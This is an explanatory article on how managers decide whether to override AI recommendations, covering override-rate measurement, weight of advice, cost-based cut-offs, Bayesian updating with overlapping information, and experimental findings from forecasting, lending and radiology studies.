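# When managers override AI recommendations

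## What an override is and how it is measured

Many managers in retail, lending, hiring and investment now make decisions after seeing a recommendation from an algorithm or AI model. The recommendation can be an action, a score or a forecast for the specific case. The manager usually makes the final decision. An override is a final decision that departs from the recommendation.

Suppose the manager of a car-parts shop is ordering brake pads for next month. Before she opens the ordering system, she expects to need 100 sets. The system, which works from past sales, recommends 140. She had forgotten that sales rose at this time last year, so the higher figure makes some sense to her. But she also knows that a garage that buys from her is about to close, which the system has no record of, so she orders 110. Her knowledge of the garage is private information, meaning information about the case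 that the algorithm did not have. Such information is the usual argument for letting a person make the final decision.

People can accept, adjust or reject an algorithm's recommendation, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*. If the algorithm recommends an order of 140, ordering 140 accepts the recommendation, ordering 110 adjusts it, and ordering 100 rejects it. Adjusting and rejecting both count as overrides, so even an order of 139 is an override. Analysts therefore have to choose a tolerance or measure how far the person moved from the recommendation. This problem doesn't arise with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

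How to interpret an override rate also depends on what happens if the manager does nothing. In most experiments, as in some workplaces, no order goes out until she has approved or changed it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls such a person a human-in-the-loop, someone who keeps the power to override the AI's recommendations. In other workplaces, orders go out automatically unless the manager stops them. Doing nothing then counts as acceptance, so a low override rate could mean that she agreed with the system or that she never looked.

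### Answering first, or seeing the recommendation at once

Most experiments on overriding use one of two designs. In the sequential design, participants make a decision alone, then see the recommendation and may revise their decision. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses this design to compare the business forecasts participants make before and after they see recommendations from a company's AI, a personal AI or both. In the concurrent design, participants see the recommendation from the start and give a single answer.

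When managers answer first, researchers can see how the recommendation changes their answers. In the brake-pad case, a researcher would see the manager go from 100 to 110. With the at-once design, the researcher would see only a recommendation of 140 and an order of 110, and could not tell whether the recommendation had raised her figure from 100 or had no effect.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, work through this ambiguity for a manager deciding whether to hire an applicant. They consider what the manager would do if the algorithm recommended hiring, recommended not hiring, or gave no recommendation. The eight possible patterns of decisions fall into four types. A manager who ignores the algorithm makes the same decision in all three cases. One who complies follows any recommendation she gets, and one who defies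 the algorithm does the opposite. The fourth type reverses her unaided decision whenever she gets a recommendation, whatever the recommendation is. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the last two types don't occur, since neither makes much sense with a reasonably designed algorithm.

Under that assumption, every override comes from a manager who is ignoring the algorithm, but a manager can also ignore the algorithm and still agree with it. A manager who was already going to hire the applicant, and who receives a recommendation to hire, looks the same as one who complied. An at-once study therefore undercounts the people whom the recommendation did not affect. A comparison group that decides without AI helps by showing how often people would have agreed on their own, but only on average, not for any one decision. A company's records of past unaided decisions do not solve this problem either,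 because they do not show how managers respond to recommendations.

The answer-first design has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions people make no independent judgement before the AI comes in, and that people may anchor on their first guess and defend it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with advice from GPT-4o, defends the design, arguing that people who see the advice straight away have less reason to engage with the problem, which can artificially raise over-reliance. Both worries are plausible, but they apply to different workplaces. Answer-first participants resemble managers who form a view before opening the system, but not those who work through a queue of pre-filled orders.

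In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 online participants, who were not specialists, to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI predictions came from Facenet, a 2015 face-recognition network that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one block of trials, participants saw the prediction from the start. In another, the same participants answered first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted their answer. They switched to the prediction in 43.58% of those cases.

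Participants overrode about 56% of the recommendations they saw in the answer-first block and about 11% in the at-once block, the latter figure calculated from the published breakdown. Most of that gap arises because the answer-first block showed no recommendation on the many pairs where the person and the AI already agreed, so those pairs were left out of its override rate. Over all pairs, the final answer differed from the AI's prediction about 9% of the time in the answer-first block, slightly less often than in the at-once block. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two blocks. Comparing override rates across studies therefore requires knowing which cases each study includes in the denominator.

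*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers that measured whether people relied on AI in the right cases. Twenty used the answer-first design and four used the at-once design, with some using both. Twenty studied lay participants or crowd workers, so a typical finding concerns a non-specialist who commits to an answer before seeing any advice.

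### Override rate, switching rate and weight of advice

The override rate is the share of recommendations that the person does not follow. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures the switching rate, which is how often a person whose first answer differs from the AI's changes to the AI's answer. This measure excludes cases of initial agreement because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, they don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

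For choices between two options a simple relation connects the two rates, provided that people do not abandon an answer that the AI shares:

override rate = share of cases with initial disagreement × (1 − switching rate)

In the answer-first block of the face-matching experiment, the person and the AI initially disagreed on about 15.4% of pairs, and 15.4% × 0.564 gives the 9% above. A manager's override rate can therefore fall while her willingness to defer stays the same, because the system's recommendations have moved closer to what she would have done anyway.

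A switching rate is practical for management research because it doesn't require a correct answer. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) uses it for a budget decision. Participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, talked to an assistant that argued the budget was too high, and decided again. The study counted a change from approval to rejection as following the assistant, whether or not the budget was too high.

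For quantities the standard measure is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The brake-pad order gives a weight of (110 − 100) ÷ (140 − 100) = 0.25, meaning that the manager moved a quarter of the way from her own figure to the recommendation. A weight of 1 would mean that she accepted the recommendation in full, and 0 that she kept her own figure. If she had moved away from the recommendation and ordered 90, the weight would have been −0.25. Researchers commonly record such cases as zero, which makes people look somewhat more receptive than they are. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the divisor is then zero. Averages can also mislead, because a mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone goes halfway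 or from one in which half the people accept everything and the other half accept nothing.

A 2022 meta-analysis of advice-taking, a statistical pooling of earlier results, covers 129 samples with 17,296 participants. On average people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. How researchers described the adviser made a difference:

| Description of the advice | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
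| Low quality | 32% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| High quality | 48% |

The usual benchmark is a 50% weight on the advice, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates tends to be more accurate than either one. By that standard, people give too much weight to their own first estimate, though the weight they give advice comes close to 50% when they believe the adviser is good. This benchmark is rough, since advice from a much better forecaster deserves more than half the weight. These figures cover advice from both people and algorithms, mostly given anonymously in one-off tasks. For AI specifically, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a mean weight of 0.51 among pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, excluding cases where the formula would have divided by zero.

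### Why the override rate does not measure quality

Whether an override was a good idea depends on whether the recommendation was right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, provide figures for all four combinations. They recruited 240 German-speaking adults who had bought or assessed used cars but did not trade in them professionally. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, on the screen from the start. The researchers picked the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. As shares of all decisions, the results were:

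| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows | 54.2% (right decision) | 15.3% (over-reliance) |
| Person overrides | 20.8% (under-reliance) | 9.7% (productive override) |

The override rate is the sum of the bottom row, 30.5%. It would have been the same had every override been productive up to the limit of the 25% of cases where the advice was wrong, or had none been. With only two options, each productive override adds a right decision and each override of correct advice removes one:

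final accuracy = accuracy of the AI + productive overrides − overrides of correct advice

Here that is 75 + 9.7 − 20.8 = 63.9%, so participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation. They rejected about 39% of the wrong recommendations and 28% of the right ones. Rejecting 30.5% of the recommendations at random would have given an accuracy near 60%, so their judgement was better than chance, but not good enough to justify overriding so often.

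Schoeffer and colleagues show that an override rate of 30% is compatible with accuracy anywhere from 40% to 100%. In their example, a person receives ten recommendations, seven of them right, and overrides three. The person gets all ten decisions right if all three overrides correct wrong recommendations, eight if two do, six if one does, and four if none do. In a choice between two options, overriding raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides correct wrong recommendations. In the stock order, overriding a wrong recommendation can still make the decision worse, because 140 can be the wrong number and 110 a worse one.

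Studies also differ in what they count as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that includes cases where a person answers wrongly, sees the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it. They also describe a newer convention that excludes these cases because the AI didn't change the answer. Only answer-first studies can apply the newer convention, because they record the person's answer before showing the AI's.

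### Three meanings of "threshold"

An override threshold is the level of confidence, evidence or expected gain at which a person departs from the recommendation. Writers use the term for three different things, all of which can be present in one shop. The first is the cut-off the manager ought to use, which depends on how likely the system is to be wrong and on what unsold stock and empty shelves would each cost. The second is the cut-off her behaviour reveals. For example, she might accept a recommendation that is within 20 sets of her own figure and change it when the gap is larger. The third is a cut-off the company may impose, such as a rule that head office must approve any change of more than 30 sets. Such a rule can hide her own cut-off, because the records will contain few large changes even if she wanted to make more.

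*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looks only at cases where the person and the AI disagree. It compares how often the person sides with the AI with how often an ideally rational decision-maker would, given the same case and the same two answers. It then splits the resulting loss into the part that comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely and the part that comes from siding with it in the wrong cases, which it calls discrimination loss. A manager who should defer in seven disagreements out of ten, and does defer in seven, may still decide poorly because she deferred in the wrong seven.

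Guo and colleagues' reliance level is a rate, not a threshold, and so are most measures the field reports. The common measures in Raees and Papangelis's review, including accuracy, agreement, switching, over-reliance and under-reliance, are all shares of decisions. A share alone is not enough to identify a manager's threshold for overriding. A manager who overrides 30% of recommendations may have a high threshold and a bad system, or a low threshold and a good system. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a case-by-case measure, such as the manager's confidence or the gap between her figure and the system's, and enough cases to find the point on that scale where she begins to override more often than not.

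## How to work out when an override is right

The right cut-off for overriding an AI is simplest to find when all mistakes are equally serious. A manager should then keep her own answer if it is more likely than the AI's to be right on the case at hand, and otherwise switch. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, derives this cut-off for an experiment in which 450 US freelancers sorted blurred images into 16 categories. The freelancers answered first and then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time. If only accuracy counted, a freelancer who disagreed with the AI should have kept her answer only when she was more than 85% sure of it. If an evaluator marked people down for relying on AI, a lower cut-off would serve her own interests better.

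### Why the AI's average accuracy misleads

The AI's chance of being right on a particular case can be far from its overall accuracy. Suppose the manager of the car-parts shop is deciding which products to stock, and the AI recommends yes or no for each. It is right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on new products, which have no sales history. The manager is right 75% of the time on new products, so she should go with her own judgement on those. If she compared her 75% with the AI's overall 90% instead of its 60%, she would never override it.

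If her mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, they disagree on 45 of every 100 new products. She is right on 30 of those and the AI on 15, so overriding all 45 recommendations adds 15 right decisions, even though a third of the overrides are mistakes. The net gain would be 15 even if their mistakes were related, because products on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect it. If new products make up a tenth of her decisions, overriding on them raises her overall accuracy from 90% to 91.5%.

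Almog's single cut-off of 85% similarly assumes that the AI is as accurate on images the freelancer finds hard as on those she finds easy. If heavy blur makes both of them less accurate, the AI is right less than 85% of the time on the images where she is unsure, so 85% is the wrong cut-off for those images.

Some systems report their confidence in each recommendation. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a user who treats that figure as the true chance that the recommendation is right, and who either accepts the recommendation or solves the task herself. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) allow for reported confidence that is too high or too low. Their ideal user knows how often the AI is right at each level of reported confidence. If the AI is right 75% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a manager who is also right 75% of the time should switch to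 its answer once its reported confidence reaches 90%.

The AI's confidence has to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which Li and Steyvers call metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence figures are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means they separate the two perfectly. Suppose a manager is right 75% of the time on every kind of case. By their formula, an AI that is right 80% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.64 would raise her accuracy to about 81%. An AI that is right 70% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.92 would raise it to about 86%, because she could better tell when to ignore it.

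Li and Steyvers tested this on 110 online participants in the United States, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which colour was most common. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time. Four of the five AI assistants were right 66% of the time and differed only in sensitivity. Participants' final answers were right 67% of the time with the least sensitive of these and 78% with the most sensitive. The fifth assistant was right only 55% of the time but had a sensitivity of 0.99, and its users' final answers were also right 78% of the time.

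### When one mistake costs more than the other

In lending, approving a loan that goes bad usually costs much more than refusing one that the applicant would have repaid. Say that a bad loan costs 5 and a good loan refused costs 1, and let *p* be the risk of default. The expected cost of approving is 5 × *p*, and the expected cost of refusing is 1 × (1 − *p*). Approving is cheaper when 5*p* < 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is below 1/6, or about 16.7%. In general:

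cut-off = cost of refusing a good loan ÷ (cost of refusing a good loan + cost of a bad loan)

With equal costs, the cut-off is 50%, the same as under the accuracy rule. With costs of 5 and 1, the cut-off is 1/6, so the manager should refuse an applicant who has an 80% chance of repaying, because the 20% chance of default is above it. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses costs of 500 and 100 and also gets 1/6, because only the ratio matters. It treats a decision as unsettled if either cost is missing, however precise the probability.

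The 5-to-1 ratio comes from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a set of 1,000 loan records that researchers have long used to test prediction methods. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, according to the repository's corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019). The ratio is a textbook figure, and a bank today would need to work out its own.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) sets out the general cut-off formula and objects to the German table of costs. Refusing an applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so a consistent table would have the same figure for both kinds of refusal. The objection is correct, but it doesn't change the cut-off. If both refusals count as 0, a good loan earns 1 and a bad one loses 5, approving is still profitable only when the risk is below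 1/6. The original table gives the wrong answer when used to add up results. In Elkan's example, a bank with one customer of each of the four kinds ends up 4 worse off and a bank that makes four good loans ends up 4 better off, a difference of 8, but the table gives a difference of 6.

The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, so a smaller risk of fraud is enough to justify refusing a larger payment.

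### How strong private information has to be

Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant has a 10% risk of default and recommends approval. The manager has information about the applicant that the AI does not have. She needs two quantities to work out whether this information justifies a refusal.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A 10% risk is odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1 to 9, and the cut-off of 1/6 is odds of 1 to 5. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more common it is among loans that go bad than among loans that borrowers repay. If 18% of defaulters had recently lost their largest customer, and 10% of those who repaid had, the likelihood ratio of that news would be 1.8. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, combines them:

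new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The manager should refuse if the new odds are above 1 to 5, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed (1/5) ÷ (1/9) = 1.8. If the AI had put the risk at 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49, the ratio would have to exceed (1/5) ÷ (1/49) = 9.8.

| AI's estimate of default risk | Odds of default | Likelihood ratio needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 to 17 | 1.13 |
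| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 3.8 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 19.8 |

If the AI puts the risk of default at 15%, a vague bad feeling might be enough to justify refusing the loan. At 2%, the manager needs stronger evidence, such as a fact that is true of half of all defaulters but only one in twenty of those who repay. The same calculation applies to reversing a refusal. If the AI puts the risk at 30%, her evidence has to be at least 2.1 times as common among those who repay as among those who default. If the company also limits the number of overrides, she needs stronger evidence still, because each one she uses is no longer available for a case that might need it more.

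None of this works if the system shows only the word "approve", because the manager then knows that the estimate was under the cut-off but not by how much. If 4% of the loans it recommends go bad, she could use 4% as her starting point, which calls for a ratio of 4.8. That would be too strict for an applicant the AI had put at 15% and too lenient for one at 1%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies this situation with 377 US residents, who judged from photographs whether people were over 21. The AI told them only whether each person was more likely to be over or under 21. The paper points out that, without further assumptions, there is no single correct Bayesian response to such advice. A generalised version of Bayes' rule fitted participants' revisions less well than two alternatives did.

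### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the evidence is new to the AI. Suppose the manager notices two late payments on the applicant's record, and such payments are 2.5 times as common among defaulters as among borrowers who repay. The AI had the same record, so its 10% already reflects them. If she multiplies anyway, the odds go from 1/9 to 0.28, the risk appears to be 22%, and she refuses the loan. The real risk is still 10%, so refusing has an expected cost of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for approving.

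The manager needs the likelihood ratio among applicants with the same AI score, which is how many times more common the evidence is among those who default than among those who repay. If the AI has already used the evidence fully, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the AI has used it in part, the ratio is between 1 and the one she would have calculated from all applicants. Few managers could state this figure, but they can usually find out which records the AI uses.

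Double counting does no harm when the decision stays the same. If the AI estimates a 2% risk, counting the late payments twice raises the apparent risk to 5%, and she still approves. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) makes the general point that a wrong way of combining probabilities does harm only when the right and wrong probabilities lead to different actions.

### A Bayesian framework for overlapping information

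Economists call treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent "correlation neglect". There is some evidence that professionals using AI do this. Kovach and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz of radiologists reading X-rays with AI assistance. Of twelve models, the one that best fitted the radiologists' stated beliefs was one in which they ignored the dependence between their own evidence and the AI's.

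*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when this neglect makes AI help harmful. In its model, the manager and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity, such as next month's demand for brake pads, by averaging some of the clues from the same pool. The clues are equally informative and have independent errors, so an estimate based on more clues is more precise, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the manager already has. If the AI uses ten clues and the manager has six of them, the overlap is 60%.

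Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI help into two parts:

improvement over deciding alone = value of the AI's new information − loss from using it badly

The value of a second opinion depends on how much its evidence overlaps with the first. In a medical example, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag has a likelihood ratio of 70, which raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If the two flags rest on separate evidence, together they raise it to 83.1%, probably enough to start treatment. If both come from reading the same X-ray in the same way, the probability stays at 6.5%.

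A manager who combines the two sources perfectly can never do worse with the AI than without it, and the AI alone can never do better than she does. If she ignores the overlap between the sources, several outcomes are possible. Augmentation means she does better with the AI than alone, and impairment means she does worse. Automation means the AI alone does best. Synergy, which Amin and colleagues call complementarity, means she and the AI together do better than either alone. Augmentation and automation occur together when the AI helps her but would do better still without her.

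Which of these applies depends on the overlap and on the AI's precision relative to hers. The figures below come from their formulas, assuming her clues are exactly as informative as the background knowledge anyone would start with.

| Overlap | Manager alone does best | Manager with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI less than 1.55 times as precise as the manager | Above 1.55 |
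| 67% | AI less than 0.68 times as precise | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | AI less precise than the manager | Never | AI more precise than the manager |

Even a weak AI helps a manager when their overlap is below 50%, because most of what it adds is new, but above 50% a weak AI impairs her judgment. At 67% overlap, with an AI half as precise as the manager, perfect use of the AI would cut her expected squared error from 0.500 to 0.483, but double counting raises it to 0.507. The harm at this overlap is modest, since a weak AI never raises her error by more than about 2%. Above a second threshold, 75% overlap in this example, synergy is impossible at any level of AI precision.

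Many overrides concern yes-or-no choices rather than forecasts of quantities. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research team, extends the model to these choices and adds trust, meaning how much weight the person gives the AI's evidence. For a person who ignores overlap, impairment is possible only when the overlap exceeds 1 − (trust ÷ 2). With full trust, this threshold is again 50%. If the person gives the AI half the weight it deserves, the threshold rises to 75%, because discounting the AI partly makes up for counting its evidence twice. But that person also gains less from a strong AI, so automation becomes the better choice sooner.

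Their formulas also show that double counting the evidence she shares with the AI can make a manager override a recommendation that she should follow. Suppose that half of all applicants default, that the manager and the AI are equally good judges, and that each separately puts an applicant's risk at 25%. That is above the cut-off under the 5-to-1 costs, so the AI recommends refusal. If their evidence were independent, the combined risk would be 10%, and she would be right to approve. If half of their evidence is the same, the combined risk is about 19%, and she should refuse. A manager who ignores the overlap would arrive at 10% and approve the loan.

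Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, an existing dataset in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. They used the answers of 315 workers who had help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. Accuracy rose from 61.2% without AI to 82.4% with it. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, while workers using it scored 85.1%, so the GPT-4o results favoured automation. Llama alone scored 78.7% and workers using it scored 79.5%, a difference too small to show which was more accurate.

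The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The theory predicts no impairment at those levels, so the test leaves its most surprising prediction open. Workers did not ignore overlap completely, but the data could not show how far they allowed for it. The larger problem was that they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Overlap was highest in maths, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning, so a company would have to estimate it separately for each kind of decision. It is probably higher for lending decisions, when the loan officer and the AI use the same file, than for these quiz questions.

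### Where the rule's assumptions fail

All of these rules assume that the manager's confidence is calibrated, meaning that when she is 80% sure, she is right 80% of the time. If she says 85% but is right only 70% of the time, she will override an AI that is right 80% of the time and lose ten points of accuracy on those cases. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) estimates large gains if designers could set people's confidence at the right level, but calls such control unrealistic. The AI's confidence is easier to correct. Li and Steyvers explain that engineers can often rescale a model's confidence figures after training to match its record, whereas improving its sensitivity usually means changing the model or its training.

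A worker's confidence also leaves out some information relevant to an override. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settled each disagreement using only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, while the real workers did so in 70%, and it raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Unlike the rule, the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning.

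A manager needs a lot of data to know how accurate the AI is on each type of case. If it was right on 12 of the last 20 new products, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%, so she can't tell whether her own 75% is better. With loans, she also can't check whether her refusals were right, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay or default. A theoretical result in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) may help. If the AI's confidence lines up perfectly with people's confidence in their own predictions, the best policy takes less experience to learn.

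The last assumption is that everyone agrees on the costs. Suppose the bank uses a ratio of 5 to 1, but a branch manager feels that a bad loan is ten times as bad as a lost customer. Her cut-off is 1/11, or 9%, so she refuses the 10% applicant even without private information. The bank would record an override, although she accepts the AI's estimate of the risk.

The threshold idea comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* credits it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the ratio of harms used to set the threshold is typically subjective and varies among doctors and patients. A person's threshold also shows the ratio they are using. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of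 prostate cancer was at least 20% must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A bank could use its managers' cut-offs in the same way to work out how they weigh one kind of error against the other, provided that the managers' estimates of risk were sound.

Disagreement over costs can change whether an override is right. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the cost formula to donated kidneys using seven cost ratios, and the probability needed to keep a kidney in the standard allocation order ranges from 10% to 91%. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a study of pretrial risk scores, finds that whether judges alone or the scores alone are preferable depends on how the analyst weighs the two kinds of error.

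### What happens to the threshold as the AI improves

Under the confidence rule, the more accurate the AI is on a type of case, the more confident a manager must be to override it. If an update raises the AI's accuracy on new products from 60% to 80%, the manager who is right 75% of the time on average should then override it only on those where she has good reason to be more than 80% sure.

A better model doesn't change the loan cut-off of 1/6, which depends only on costs, but it does change how much evidence is needed to cross it. It separates good applicants from bad ones more sharply, so an applicant who used to score 10% may now score 2%, which raises the required likelihood ratio from 1.8 to 9.8. Another applicant may move from 10% to 15%, which lowers the required ratio. A better model may also use facts that only the manager used to have. Once the ordering system has data on garage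 closures, the closing garage no longer justifies ordering fewer brake pads than the system recommends.

Improving the AI does not always bring in such facts. Amin and colleagues show that if the AI gains clues at random from the same sources, the overlap stays roughly constant. If the manager already knows 30% of what those sources contain, she will know about 30% of whatever the AI learns from them. New sources, such as a new sensor or database, can raise or lower the overlap.

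If a manager ignores the overlap between her information and the AI's, a better AI can at first make her forecasts worse. At 67% overlap, raising the AI's precision from a tenth of hers to three-tenths slightly increases her forecasting error. Further improvements reduce the error, and eventually the AI forecasts better alone than she does with its help. Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. That conclusion depends on the AI having enough left to learn. Suppose the manager knows 40 relevant facts, and the AI's sources contain only 30, of which she knows 10. Even if the AI learned all 30, it would have less evidence than she does, and her forecasts with its help would still be better than its own.

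## How people weigh their own judgement against the AI's

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) find that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they have useful private information. They call this naive advice weighting. A manager who followed the rules above would instead vary the weights, staying close to the AI's forecast when the AI had all her information and departing from it when she knew something the AI didn't.

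### The same weight in every case

Suppose the manager of the car-parts shop expects to sell 100 wiper blades and 100 oil filters next month, and the ordering system forecasts 140 of each. She has no private information about wiper blades. Her figure is lower only because she has forgotten that sales rose at this time last year, so the best forecast is the system's 140. Her figure for oil filters is lower because a taxi firm that bought 40 a month has just left town. The system has no record of this, so the best forecast is her own 100. She goes halfway on both products:

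| | Her forecast | System's forecast | Best forecast | Halfway | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiper blades | 100 | 140 | 140 | 120 | 20 too low |
| Oil filters | 100 | 140 | 100 | 120 | 20 too high |

She followed the system too little on wiper blades and too much on oil filters. She could reduce her combined error of 40 only by giving the system's advice a different weight for each product. If she went three-quarters of the way to the system's figure on both, she would forecast 130 of each, which is 10 out on wiper blades and 30 out on oil filters, so the combined error would still be 40. Her average weight of advice is 50%, the usual benchmark for good advice-taking, so a study of averages alone would not reveal these errors.

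Balakrishnan and colleagues ran three experiments on demand forecasting. In the first, online participants forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's forecast for each. They stayed too close to the algorithm's forecast when their private information was valuable and not close enough when it wasn't. This tendency to average their own forecasts with the algorithm's raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

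In the second experiment, the researchers told participants which inputs the algorithm used, an approach they call feature transparency. This reduced prediction error by 25%. It works even if nobody explains how the algorithm combines its inputs. A manager who knows that the ordering system uses only past sales can work out that it has allowed for last year's rise in wiper blade sales but not for the loss of the taxi firm.

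The third experiment tried to stop people from averaging by encouraging them to depart from the algorithm's forecast only on the basis of their private information. Prediction error fell by 34%. The earlier order of 110 brake pads fits this approach if the garage that was about to close usually bought 30 sets a month. The manager subtracts 30 from the system's 140 without using her own first estimate of 100. Her weight of advice is still only 0.25, so she seems to have discounted the system heavily, even though she accepted its whole forecast and corrected it for one fact.

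*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for their own forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information they have and it lacks. In both cases, the company feeds the answer into the algorithm. The paper proves that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions, because human judgement contains random error. A manager's own forecast mixes the information only she has with her mistakes about data the algorithm already has, such as last year's sales, and the company can't easily separate the two. Asking only for the adjustment leaves that data to the algorithm.

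Giving people more detail and more control can lead to worse adjustments, however. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) tested three designs that differed in how much they revealed about the forecast. The transparent designs split the forecast into components, as forecasters do when they separate a trend from a seasonal pattern. Transparency reduced the number of harmful adjustments, but when users could adjust the components, their changes varied widely and did the most harm overall. Adjusting components is much more demanding for a manager than reading a list of inputs. Users were most satisfied with the design that revealed nothing, so a company that chose a system based on its managers' preferences might choose badly.

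### Why AI predictions did not help radiologists on average

Balakrishnan and colleagues studied online participants. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists, about 60% of whom had used AI tools in their work. It is the August 2026 version of the radiologist study that Kovach and colleagues describe.

The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from a Stanford hospital. For each possible abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and also gave a probability for each abnormality. The main results cover two broad categories of abnormality, those in the lungs and those in or around the heart.

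The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. CheXpert used only the image, so radiologists who saw the history had information that it lacked. Most of the radiologists saw each patient once, but 68 assessed the same patients both with and without AI. About half of these 68 waited at least two weeks before seeing a patient again, so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier answers.

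Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the patient's history. The results held under several other definitions of the right answer, but accuracy still means agreement with experts.

The AI model CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's own judgement would have beaten 86% of them. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

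The AI did not change radiologists' performance on average, because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. It also helped when they were unsure and hurt when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave each source of evidence, where a weight of 1 means counting it at full strength. The radiologists gave their own assessment a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of disease, and the AI then gives a prediction that is 20 times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. If that evidence were new to her, full weight would raise her estimate to 95%, while a weight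 of 0.26 would raise it to about 69%. These weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, so they aren't comparable with the weight-of-advice figures for forecasts.

Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain why the AI made some decisions worse. A radiologist who makes only this mistake still adjusts her judgement in the right direction, but not far enough. She will leave some decisions unchanged that she should have changed, but any change she does make will be an improvement.

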